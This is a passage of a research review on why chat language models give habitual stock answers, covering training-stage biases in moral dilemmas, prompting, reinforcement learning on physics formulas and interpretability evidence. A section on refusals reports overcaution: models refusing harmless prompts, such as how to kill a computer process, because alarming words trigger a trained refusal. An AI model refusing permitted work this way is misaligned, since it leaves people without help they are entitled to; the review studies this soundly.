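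It is less clear which stage of training causes this. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which training on demonstrations preserved diversity and training on preferences reduced it. After preference training, all the answers to a given question meant the same thing for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. But *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes another study, in which models asked to make random draws gave less varied results with every stage of training after pretraining. Training on demonstrations may therefore contribute too, at least on some tasks.

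Training can also remove a habit. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared essays by the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model used about four em dashes in 8,186 words and the chat model used none, while an OpenAI chat model used 14 per 1,000 words. The sample is small and OpenAI's base model wasn't available, but the contrast suggests that the effect of training depends on what each developer rewards.

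### Moral dilemmas and the answer "no"

The best-known comparison of a model before and after tuning comes from moral psychology. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. They found an omission bias, which is a preference for doing nothing even when acting would do more good, and a yes–no bias, which is a preference for answering "no" even when the question has been reversed so that "no" means the opposite.

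An example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the second bias. You are on an important call, and your roommate has a serious problem. Do you leave the call to help? Do you stay on the call rather than help? Answering "no" to both gives contradictory advice.

The first three experiments compared the models with people:

- In the first, 285 people and the four models responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good. In those conflicts, the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing. People chose it about half the time either way.
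- The second experiment, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas to test for consistency. The models again favored inaction, and most of them also favored "no".
- The third, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. 404 Media reports that people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no" wordings, while the gaps for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

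To find the source of the biases, the fourth experiment compared a version of Llama 3.1 that had only been pretrained, the chat version, and Centaur, a version researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chat version showed strong omission and yes–no biases, and the other two didn't. Maier told Dolan that efforts to align the model for chatbot use had "induced" the biases.

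The study is evidence of a response habit that came with tuning, as the scripted-response explanation predicts, and not of recitation. Its dilemmas were not altered versions of classic problems with a stock answer. Even if a model had seen some of them in pretraining, a memorized verdict would favor the same outcome however the question was worded. These models kept answering "no" when the question was reworded, which reversed their advice.

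The base model's lack of average bias is weaker evidence that the habit was absent before tuning. A model that ignored the question and answered at random would also show no average bias. The base model might also have had a slight preference that tuning amplified. If tuning raises each answer's probability to the third power and rescales the results to sum to one, a 55% preference for "no" becomes 65%, and a small experiment could easily miss the 55% preference but detect the 65% one.

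Centaur helps a little here because it shows that further training doesn't always produce these biases. But it was trained on human choices, and the people in these experiments showed little yes–no bias, so we would expect Centaur to show little too.

### Inaction, a word or a place on the page

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) examined what such a habit consists of by testing eight chat models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In the first version of one dilemma, a friend is waiting for your instruction to euthanize a badly injured deer, and you are asked whether you will give it. In the second, the friend is about to euthanize the deer, and you are asked whether you will stop them. Answering "no" means doing nothing in both versions, but the deer lives in the first and dies in the second.

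| Model | "No" in both versions | "Yes" in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

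In each family with two sizes, the larger model was less biased toward inaction. Both sizes had been through chat training, so that training doesn't produce a fixed amount of bias. The rates are higher than they would be on ordinary dilemmas because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which simulated philosophers disagreed. The average bias on these was about 30%, compared with 17% on a random sample of the larger collection.

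They interpret answering "no" to both versions as omission bias. But "no" always meant inaction in this test, so a preference for the word "no" would produce the same result.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated some of these possibilities in 1.35 million trials with ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. When a question ends in "yes or no", a model may favor the word "no", the option printed last, or the verdict that "no" expresses. Huang asked models both whether they approved of a course of action and whether they opposed it, switched the order of "yes" and "no", and in other trials replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B.

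Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking off, was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse a course of action when endorsing it required a "yes" than when it required a "no". A preference for the word "no" accounted for 70 of those points, and a preference for the last option accounted for the other 21. With neutral labels, the model showed no clear preference for either verdict, so its apparent extreme moral caution came almost entirely from these two preferences.

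OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning off, had nearly the opposite problem. Reversing the question made little difference, but with neutral labels the model strongly preferred affirmative verdicts, scoring 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. An ordinary test with reversed questions would have missed this preference. Huang tested only chat models, so the results can't show where these preferences came from, but they suggest that not every chat model tends to say "no".

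*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) is poor evidence that models generally prefer "no" outside moral questions. Braun tested five chat models on legal and linguistic questions and concluded that in English they favor "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. The published counts don't really support this. Each model answered 3,394 English questions in both a "Do you agree?" and a "Do you disagree?" version, so a consistent model would say "no" 3,394 times, once per question. Four of the models said it only 2,374 to 2,712 times, which is a preference for "yes", and GPT-4o was close to balanced at 3,453. Braun found an increase in "no" by comparing the "disagree" answers with the wrong option in the neutral version of the questions.

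### Values that barely moved

A model can change how it answers moral questions without changing what it values. For *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) used GPT-4 to write 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to eat a dish you dislike because a friend worked hard on it. They listed the values on each side (in this example, the friend's care and your honesty) and measured how often a model's choices favored each value over the opposing ones.

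An appendix compares the base and chat versions of Llama-3-70B. The two differed in their preferences among emotions, but their other differences were small. For traditional values, for instance, the scores were 3.64% and 0.08%. By comparison, two different chat models scored 9.4% and −9.7% for truthfulness.

This result is compatible with Cheung and colleagues' result because the two studies measured different things. A model could become much more likely to say "no" while its average preference between honesty and care across hundreds of dilemmas stayed about the same. Many reversals on individual dilemmas could also cancel out in the averages.

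The result may not hold for other models either. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) measured how far instruction tuning moved models on a map of values. The distance was 0.18 for Llama 2 7B and 6.03 for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper takes this as a sign that later training methods constrain values more strongly, but the mapping technique can distort distances, so the size of the difference is uncertain. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that the Llama and Qwen chat models were more willing than their base models to let personal preference override a norm, but the shift differed between families.

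An earlier study, *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024), suggested that preference training makes models more decisive. Most models were uncertain about ambiguous moral choices, but four large commercial models with extensive preference training were confident and tended to agree with one another. We would expect this from amplification, or from raters who reward the same verdicts, but not from a script of declining to choose. The four models also differed from the others in size and many other ways, so preference training is only one possible cause.

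### Refusals set off by words

Chat models' refusals are a clearer example of models responding to a general type of question and ignoring the details. A model trained to refuse violent requests may also refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a process, which means to stop a running program.

*XSTest* (2023) measured how often models wrongly refuse safe prompts, using 250 prompts, many of which contained alarming words. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused another 2%, while Llama 2 in its original setup refused many more. Mistral's model fully refused 0.8% and partly refused 0.8%. When the researchers added a standard instruction to behave safely, those figures rose to 9.6% and 9.2%. The model's training had not changed, so an instruction in the prompt can produce much the same behavior as training.

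*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests how training might lead a model to refuse harmless requests. The paper takes harmful requests from safety training and removes only the explicitly harmful words. The remaining phrases are harmless, but the model has repeatedly seen them just before a refusal. In the model's internal states, the harmless requests it refused were closer to these phrases than the harmless requests it answered were. An ordinary phrase could therefore trigger a refusal because it often accompanied harmful words in training.

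*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) describes a related study that traces needless refusals to the attention models give to harmful words. Another study it describes finds that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. If so, a single phrase might be enough to start a refusal, and the rest of the reply would follow from that opening.

In these refusals, a cue triggers a scripted response. They are similar to template-matching errors because the model treats a harmless request as the dangerous one it resembles. But the model isn't reciting the answer to an original problem, so the refusals show that training can link a cue to a scripted response, but not that it does so for riddles.

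### Different prompts and mixed training

One problem with nearly all comparisons of base and chat models is that a base model only continues text, so researchers usually have to give it a different prompt. Chiu and colleagues wrote a new prompt for the Llama-3-70B base model and couldn't get usable answers from the base versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral. When the prompts differ, either the prompt or the training may have caused a difference in the answers.

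Including solved examples in the prompt can reverse which model does better. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared base and chat models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but included no solved examples, the base models did better, by as much as 32.67% for Llama3-70B. The chat models matched or beat the base models only when the prompt included solved examples.

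The second problem is that chat training combines several methods. Developers usually train a model on demonstrations, which are examples of good responses to copy, before or alongside preference training. *Whose Norms?* notes that Meta used both for Llama 3.1. The fourth experiment by Cheung and colleagues therefore shows that the chat model acquired or strengthened its biases somewhere in this process. The model could have learned to be cautious from the demonstrations, before preference training began. Maier's criticism of relying on people's ratings may be right, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of those ratings.

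### The missing test

No published study seems to have tested the base and chat versions of the same model on altered forms of famous riddles or dilemmas. Munjal and colleagues come closest, since they also tested altered mathematics problems and found that the chat models' scores fell sharply. But those problems have no famous stock answer, and a drop in scores alone doesn't show template matching.

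The direct test would take fairly little compute. Researchers could give every version of a model the same text, ending just before the answer, and calculate the log-odds of the stock answer against the correct one. The base model wouldn't need to follow instructions. Researchers should also test the version that has been trained on demonstrations but not yet on preferences, which some developers publish. The Olmo 3 family, for example, includes public versions from before and after training on demonstrations.

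The formulas suggest how to analyze the results. With typicality bias, preference training changes the log-odds as follows:

new log-odds = γ × old log-odds + (difference in true reward ÷ β)

Suppose the log-odds of the stock answer before preference training are 1 for one altered problem and 3 for another. If the training only amplifies existing preferences, multiplying the log-odds by γ = 3, they become 3 and 9. If it only adds a fixed preference of 4 for that kind of answer, they become 5 and 7. With many problems, researchers could plot the new log-odds against the old. A slope greater than 1 would indicate amplification, and a shift of the whole line would indicate an added preference.

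In practice the reward difference would vary between problems, so the points wouldn't fall exactly on a line. Riddles and moral problems could still be plotted separately. If the line for riddles became steeper while the line for moral problems shifted toward the stock response, that would be good evidence that preference training amplifies a frequency prior for riddles and adds a script for moral problems.

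## What prompts, warnings and further training change

A model that gives the stock answer to an altered problem may have missed the change, noticed it but had no better answer, or had a better answer and not used it. Researchers can partly separate these possibilities by giving the model different kinds of help. One kind is a warning that the usual answer doesn't apply, without any detail about what changed. If the warning fixes the error, the model had missed the change; otherwise, the error comes from a later step.

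### Physics formulas outside their range

Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*, ran a thorough test of this kind with physics formulas in place of riddles. Many formulas are accurate only under certain conditions. For example, extra carbon dioxide in the air traps heat. For a small increase, the added heating in watts per square meter is roughly

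5.35 × (C − C₀) ÷ C₀

where C₀ is the old concentration and C is the new one. For a large increase, the heating follows a logarithm instead:

5.35 × ln(C ÷ C₀)

When the concentration rises from 280 to 285 parts per million, the two formulas give almost the same result, 0.096 and 0.095. When it doubles to 560, the linear formula gives 5.35 and the logarithmic one gives 3.71, so a model that still uses the linear formula overstates the heating by 44%.

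Ran and colleagues collected 72 such cases, which they call mechanisms, from atmospheric and environmental science. They wrote each problem in four versions that differ by one sentence:

- The usual formula applies.
- A changed condition puts the problem outside the usual formula's range.
- The condition has changed, and an added sentence states the right formula.
- The condition has changed, and an added sentence warns that the usual formula doesn't hold, without giving the right one.

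One study tested nine open-weight models, most with thinking both on and off, for a total of 16 configurations. Accuracy was 13 to 57 percentage points lower when the changed condition ruled out the usual formula. With thinking off, the accuracy of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M3 fell by 12 to 32 points on similar problems.

The less familiar formulas may be harder, but that probably doesn't fully explain this drop. The usual formula produces a specific wrong number, and 32% to 69% of the wrong answers, depending on the configuration, fell within 2% of it. In a separate set of textbook problems, changes that ruled out the usual method lowered accuracy by 12.7 points more than changes that left it valid.

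The bare warning raised accuracy by only 0.7 to 8.4 points. When the problem stated the right formula, accuracy came within 14 points of that on the unaltered version in every configuration. Stating the right formula also implies that the usual one is wrong, but the bare warning conveyed that too and helped little, so most of the gain probably came from the formula itself. Failing to notice the change therefore explains only a small part of these errors.

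### Having the right formula and using it

Ran and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle whether the models lacked the formulas or failed to recall them. Some of their other results suggest that recall was often the problem. When Qwen3.5-9B made 64 attempts at each altered problem, it got at least one right for all but 5 of about 70 mechanisms, though a few of its rare successes may have been luck. Telling this model to recall the relevant formulas before solving gave it no new information but raised its accuracy by 11 points. The same instruction raised accuracy by about 1 point for Qwen3-8B, which never solved 14 of the mechanisms.

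DeepSeek V4 Flash also had difficulty choosing among formulas. On 17 mechanisms, it got 23% of the altered problems right with no help, 54% with a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one, and 97% with only the right formula. The handbook therefore removed about 40% of the model's errors, and most of the rest disappeared when the model no longer had to choose.

The researchers asked DeepSeek V4 Flash to state, along with each answer, whether the usual formula held. It answered no for 32% of the altered problems and 6% of the unaltered ones, so its judgment had some value. But its wrong answers to altered problems matched the usual formula about as often when it had judged the formula valid (52%) as when it had judged it invalid (53%).

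These percentages cover only wrong answers, so a correct judgment might still have led to more right ones. The model also gave its judgment within the program that computed the answer, possibly after it had chosen a formula. In another experiment, the researchers asked for the judgment first. They compared the model's accuracy with and without a reminder of that judgment, on problems where it had rejected the usual formula. DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy was 2.5 points higher with the reminder, which is within the margin of error.

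The results fit the frequency prior fairly well. A formula that is common in textbooks would have a high probability, and a model could keep producing it even after stating that it doesn't apply. But nobody counted the formulas in the training text. The altered problems also keep nearly all of the original wording, which could be cueing the formula instead. The experiments didn't compare models before and after preference training, so they don't test the scripted-response explanation. Raters seem to have little reason to favor the wrong formula, though they might not notice it.

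### Warnings about altered puzzles

Unlike these physics problems, a riddle usually has a right answer that is obvious to anyone who looks for it, so a warning might help more. Jang and colleagues tested this on altered mathematics problems. Their collection also includes 80 altered puzzles based on ten classics. In one puzzle, a car arrives at a partly full parking garage with infinitely many spaces. The attendant can send it to an empty space, but the wording recalls a famous puzzle about a full hotel with infinitely many rooms, where every guest has to move. In another, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile. One model changed this to "temporarily infertile" and applied the Fibonacci sequence, which solves a classic puzzle about breeding rabbits.

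Jang and colleagues describe three ways in which the reasoning goes wrong. A model may dismiss a condition as a typo, keep reinterpreting the question instead of accepting its plain meaning, or follow only part of the instructions, usually the last or most noticeable part. The cue explanation predicts that a model will follow only the noticeable part. The other two errors seem more like justifications for a familiar solution, which would fit the frequency prior better. But as with the car-wash replies, the written reasoning may not reveal what caused the answer.

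The researchers gave Qwen3-32B, with thinking on, three versions of their note about typos and following instructions. They also tried cutting off its thinking after 2,000 tokens and making it answer. The problems came from the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students, and MATH500, a standard test set.

| Condition | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH500 | Original MATH500 |
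| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 29.6% | 72.8% | 30.6% | 85.5% |
| Most effective note | 42.7% | 75.7% | 40.5% | 85.5% |
| Thinking cut off early | 51.5% | 28.7% | 42.0% | 68.0% |

The best note removed less than a third of the gap between altered and original problems. If the gap came only from template matching, we could conclude that a modest share of it arises because models disregard the change.

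But part of the gap probably comes from faulty problems. A language model wrote the alterations, and another model and then a person checked them, yet three of the six mathematics samples in the paper are wrong. One asks for the solutions of (x² + 2x + 1) ÷ (x² − 1) = 2, and its answer includes x = −1, which makes the denominator zero. Another gives 1/36 as the smallest value of a fraction that can be as small as 1/84. The third asks for the least value of a sum that has none, because one of its numbers can be anything greater than 1. A model that solved these correctly would lose the points. The puzzles are better evidence, although they draw on only ten classics.

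### When more thinking helps

Cutting off the thinking improved the altered problems, which suggests that some errors develop during the reasoning. Besides Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Jang and colleagues ran two other models with thinking both on and off:

| Model | Altered puzzles, thinking off | Altered puzzles, thinking on | Altered AIME, thinking off | Altered AIME, thinking on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
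| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 43.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 42.7% | 20.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 50.7% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 52.2% | 46.1% |

Thinking lowered every model's puzzle score except Gemini's. With thinking on, the early part of Qwen3-32B's reasoning reflected the altered conditions more often (96% of attempts, compared with 84% with thinking off), but fewer of those attempts ended in the right answer (38%, compared with 74%). The test for whether the reasoning reflected the conditions was lenient, because a small model passed any attempt that partly resembled the correct solution. Even so, the pattern is similar to DeepSeek V4 Flash rejecting a formula and then using it.

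Jang and colleagues suspect that the reinforcement learning used to train thinking modes strengthens habitual solutions, but they didn't isolate its effect. If they are right, it would be a fourth source of template-matching errors. This training typically rewards correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, which distinguishes it from pretraining and preference training.

Newer results suggest that thinking helps. Ran and colleagues tested models on 46 held-out trap problems, which are textbook problems with one condition changed so that the usual method fails. Turning thinking on raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 56.5% to 97.1% and GPT-5.5's from 78.3% to 98.6%. It also raised the trap scores of all seven open models tested both ways, though Gemma 4 E4B gained only 3.5 points. On the 72 mechanisms, thinking didn't consistently narrow the gap between unaltered and altered versions.

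The models in the newer study are more recent, but the kind of problem may also affect the results. Longer reasoning can find the less familiar method that a physics trap often needs. But an altered puzzle often has a simpler answer than the original, and a model that reasons for longer may reject it as too simple. In the rabbit puzzle, the model dismissed the literal reading as trivial.

DeepSeek V4 Flash's 97% score also shows that it could solve nearly all of the traps, so its errors with thinking off were mostly failures to recall or choose a method, at least on these problems.

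### Stating the goal before answering

A prompt can also change the order in which a model works. Jo, an independent researcher, tested several prompts with the car-wash question on Claude Sonnet 4.5, running each 20 times. With no added instructions, the model never recommended driving, which is the correct answer. When Jo told it to work through four headings that job candidates use to structure interview answers (situation, task, action and result), it recommended driving 17 times. When Jo instead added facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, it did so only 6 times, so having the relevant fact in the prompt was often not enough.

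The difference seems to lie in the "task" heading. In all 17 correct replies, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the 3 wrong ones it described the task in terms of the person. Once the model has written that the car must get there, those words influence every later token. But in about 10% of the wrong replies across the study, the model acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash and still recommended walking.

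The follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tested Sonnet 4.6. The short prompt with the four headings worked in all 100 trials. Jo then tested the same headings inside a prompt of more than 60 lines from a working interview-coaching product. The model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

The long prompt also told the model to lead with specifics and keep its answers brief. In a separate manual test with this product, a reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four headings and ended by telling the user to drive. Jo concludes that the long prompt made the model commit to an answer before reasoning. This is plausible, but Jo didn't remove the instruction to lead with specifics and rerun the test, so the length of the prompt or something else in it may have caused the failures instead.

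Both studies are small, with one author and one question tested on two Claude models. The follow-up didn't run Sonnet 4.6 without any prompt, so we don't know how much the headings helped it. The results mildly favor the cue explanation, because the short distance lost its influence when the model stated the goal first. Like the distance experiments, they don't show where that influence came from.

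*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* tested three general instructions on two models, using its full set of impossible requests. All three made the models point out the problem and decline more often. An open-ended instruction to check first whether the task was feasible worked best. Requiring an explicit verdict before the model could continue worked least well, perhaps because the model gave the verdict as a formality and then ignored it. The test included no feasible requests, so the models may have just become more willing to decline any request. This is a serious concern because only one of the twelve prompt comparisons that Li and colleagues made on matched pairs showed an improvement.

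The paper also overstates how often models comply after noticing the problem. It reports rates of 86% for GLM-5.1 and 53% for Claude Opus 4.7, but leaves out replies in which the model noticed the problem and declined. Including them lowers the rates to about 56% and 17%.

### Training models to use other formulas

If a model rarely produces the right formula, training might make it do so more often. Ran and colleagues tried this with reinforcement learning on small models. For each problem, the model wrote eight programs, and the training made correct programs more probable and incorrect ones less probable. When all eight were wrong, there was no difference to learn from. If each program has a probability p of being correct, the chance that a group contains both correct and incorrect programs is

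1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸

This is 57% when p is 10%, 8% when p is 1%, and zero when p is zero.

Before reinforcement learning, there were 14 mechanisms that Qwen3-8B had never solved and 5 that Qwen3.5-9B had never solved. The training taught the models only 3 of these 19. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B further on eight mechanisms it hadn't learned. It learned none of them, and for seven of the eight, none of about 8,500 further attempts per mechanism earned a reward.

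Reinforcement learning worked much better when the model first trained on worked examples. The researchers chose 17 mechanisms that Qwen3-8B had rarely solved and still hadn't learned through reinforcement learning. They randomly assigned each mechanism zero, one, two or four examples of a correct program, trained the model on these examples, and then repeated the same reinforcement learning. Final accuracy was 61 points higher for mechanisms with examples than for those without. With a single example, accuracy was 3.3% after training on it and 55% after reinforcement learning. The example apparently made the right formula just probable enough for the reward to strengthen it. A smaller replication on Ministral 3 8B also found higher accuracy with examples, but its margin of error was too wide to confirm the effect.

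Training Qwen3-8B to match the probabilities of a frozen copy of itself that was given the right formula also worked. For seven mechanisms that the model had never solved, this raised accuracy on the altered problems from 0% to 71%. When the copy was given a formula for a different mechanism, accuracy stayed at 0%. Including the right formula as a sentence in the training examples had no clear effect, so the model seems to have needed training in using the formula as well as a statement of it.

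These experiments support the view that a model's existing probabilities limit which alternatives it can learn by trial and error. That is compatible with the frequency prior, but it doesn't show that pretraining frequencies set those probabilities. The experiments also provide little evidence about altered riddles. The model can already produce the plain answer to those, so reinforcement learning might need no worked examples.

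Training also had different effects on judging whether a formula applies and on solving the problem. When the researchers rewarded Qwen3-8B for correctly judging whether the usual formula applied, it became much better at telling altered problems from unaltered ones, even for mechanisms it had not been trained on. But its accuracy in solving altered problems with those mechanisms rose by no more than 9 points. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model learned to solve many altered problems but became somewhat worse at judging whether the usual formula applied to them.

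The errors that remained after answer-based training also looked more like template matching. Before training, 30% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers to altered problems matched the value given by the usual formula, and afterward 75% did. The remaining errors came from a different mix of mechanisms, so the increase doesn't mean that the habit grew stronger on any one mechanism. But the share also rose by about 20 points on mechanisms outside the training set, and it didn't rise that way after training with random rewards.

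None of the successful training noticeably lowered accuracy on the unaltered versions of the same problems, so the models didn't simply replace one misapplied method with another. But some may have learned a formula that works for both versions. The logarithmic formula for carbon dioxide, for example, is also accurate for small increases, so a model that always used it would answer both versions correctly without checking how large the increase was.

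## Evidence from inside the models

A model's stock answer to an altered riddle doesn't show whether the model also computed the right answer along the way. Researchers with access to the model's internal numbers can sometimes find out by recording what it computes at each step, changing some of those values and checking whether the answer changes. Most of this work uses small open-weight models, because developers don't give outsiders this kind of access to their strongest models.

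A brief search found no study that traces an altered riddle or moral dilemma through a model in this way, though one may exist, especially among AI companies' own publications. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, mentioned earlier, covers questions like the car-wash one, which had no memorized original. The rest of the evidence comes from simpler cases, such as memorized sums, passages from Wikipedia and false statements about capital cities.

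### Tools for looking inside

For each token, a model keeps a long list of numbers, its activations. Every layer of the model adds two contributions to this list:

new activations = old activations + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention output combines the contributions of the layer's attention heads, and the feed-forward network processes the information already at each token. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activations into a score for each possible next token.

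| Tool | What researchers do | What it can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction or probe | Find a pattern in the activations that differs between two kinds of prompt | Correlation |
| Logit lens | Convert the activations into token scores at a middle layer, to see which answer is ahead there | Correlation |
| Steering | Add a direction to the activations while the model answers | Cause |
| Ablation | Switch off a component or remove a direction | Cause |
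| Activation patching | Copy activations from one prompt into the model's run on another | Cause |
| Circuit | Look for a small set of components and connections that reproduces the behavior by itself | Cause, if researchers confirm it by intervening |

Probes and the logit lens can show that information is present, but a model may never use it. Interventions can show that an answer depends on a component, but they can also push a model into a state it would never reach by itself, so a large effect doesn't prove that the component normally decides the answer. A circuit also may not be unique. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports a shift in the field from looking for one minimal circuit to describing families of circuits that work equally well.

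Matched pairs are well suited to activation patching. Suppose a model names the horse in the altered cowboy riddle but answers correctly when the same facts appear in an ordinary travel question. Researchers could copy the last token's activations from the travel question into the riddle, one layer at a time. The layer at which the answer changed would suggest where in the network the model selects the memorized answer.

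### A direction between memory and reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a difference between questions that a model has to reason about and questions that it can answer from memory. Their reasoning set included school mathematics problems, and their memory set included trivia. They also used MMLU-Pro, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, which GPT-4o sorted by how much reasoning each one needed. At every layer, they took the activations at the last token of each question and calculated

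direction = average on reasoning questions − average on memory questions

In both the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B, reasoning questions mostly fell on one side and memory questions on the other. Programming tasks, which need both reasoning and memory, fell near the middle in the two base models tested on them.

To test for cause, the researchers steered the four base models by adding a multiple of the direction to their activations. They pushed toward reasoning on the reasoning questions and toward memory on the memory questions. Accuracy before and after steering was as follows:

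| Base model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | School mathematics (GSM8K) | MMLU-Pro, memory | Trivia (PopQA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2% → 33.5% | 49.0% → 53.1% | 41.1% → 48.3% | 33.4% → 35.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2% → 44.7% | 61.9% → 63.5% | 37.5% → 50.1% | 29.2% → 30.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.8% → 21.7% | 35.1% → 36.2% | 37.8% → 43.6% | 30.1% → 30.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3% → 16.5% | 11.5% → 12.3% | 19.4% → 25.0% | 19.2% → 20.1% |

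Steering clearly affects accuracy, but unevenly. Gemma gained 15.5 points on the MMLU-Pro reasoning questions but only 1.6 on school mathematics, which would be surprising if steering switched on a general ability to reason. The researchers also knew in advance whether each question needed reasoning or recall, and so which way to steer. In ordinary use nobody sorts the questions for the model, and an altered riddle looks like one that can be answered from memory.

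In the experiment that came closest to testing altered problems, Hong and colleagues used GSM-Symbolic, which takes 100 problems from GSM8K and produces 50 versions of each by changing the numbers and other details. When they pushed models away from reasoning, accuracy fell more on the new versions than on the originals. A very slight push raised accuracy a little on the originals. The researchers suspect that the models had seen GSM8K in training and partly remembered it.

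That is plausible, and it suggests that a model can rely on memory for a familiar problem and do worse when the numbers change. But the usual method can still solve most of these new versions. The experiment also measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the wrong answers were the memorized ones.

In another test, the researchers collected 184 questions that Llama 3 8B had answered incorrectly and that fell on the unexpected side of the direction. Steering toward the expected side corrected 21% of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model started with every answer wrong, so its score could only rise. MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten options, so random guessing would get about 10% right.

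One of the corrected answers shows that more reasoning isn't always better. The question was how fast a sound wave travels through air if its frequency is four times as high. The model calculated a quarter of the original speed. After the researchers steered it toward memory, it correctly answered that the speed doesn't depend on the frequency.

It's also unclear whether the direction represents reasoning at all. Mathematics problems are full of numbers and conditions, while trivia questions are short and name people and places, so the average difference between the two sets will partly reflect topic and wording. Hong and colleagues reply that the same direction separates the questions across subjects, formats and two languages, which rules out some superficial differences. But physics and algebra problems may still share a style of wording that trivia questions lack.

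A more relevant test would be to steer a model toward reasoning while it answers altered riddles, and count how often it gives the stock answer. If it did so less often than when steered equally strongly in a random direction, that would show that the reasoning direction affects the error, whatever it represents.

In three of the study's four model families, questions fell at similar positions along the direction in the base and chat versions, layer by layer. Whatever the direction reflects, these models seem to have acquired most of it in pretraining.

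### Do recall and reasoning use different parts?

If a model had one set of components for recalling answers and another for working them out, researchers could switch off the first set and see whether memorized answers disappeared. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) reports such a separation. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions, identified the components that responded differently to the two kinds, and disabled them.

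| Components disabled | Change in recall accuracy | Change in reasoning accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components of equal size | −2% | −2% |

The pattern is encouraging, but with only 30 questions of each kind, each of the large effects amounts to four or five questions. The abstract extends the finding to Llama and Mistral models, although the experiments use only the Qwen model. It also places recall in the early and middle layers and reasoning in the deeper ones, but the consistently specialized layers don't fit this description. Two of the three reasoning layers were layers 1 and 2, and the recall layers ranged from 3 to 25.

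The questions are also a problem. One recall question asks for the capital of France. The matching reasoning question states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. A model could answer both from memory. The reasoning question is also much longer. Since 74% of the model's attention heads responded differently to the two kinds of question, much of the difference may come from the form of the questions.

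Other studies locate memory elsewhere in the network. In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) tested models from the GPT-Neo and Pythia families on passages the models could reproduce word for word. They altered one layer at a time so that each token could use information only from itself. Altering a layer in the last quarter of the network sharply reduced recitation and barely affected scores on general tests, while altering an early layer damaged the model's general abilities.

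These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because reciting a passage and recalling a capital city are different tasks. But they make it unlikely that all memorized material is stored in one place. The stock answer to a riddle resembles both a passage and a fact, since the model may have memorized the exact text or only the answer.

The results in *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) complicate any clean separation between recall and reasoning. The researchers switched off attention heads that were active on trivia questions in two DeepSeek models trained to reason at length. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, scores on all four mathematics and science tests fell to zero, so the mathematics evidently depended on heads that trivia also used. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the same procedure raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 40% to 50%.

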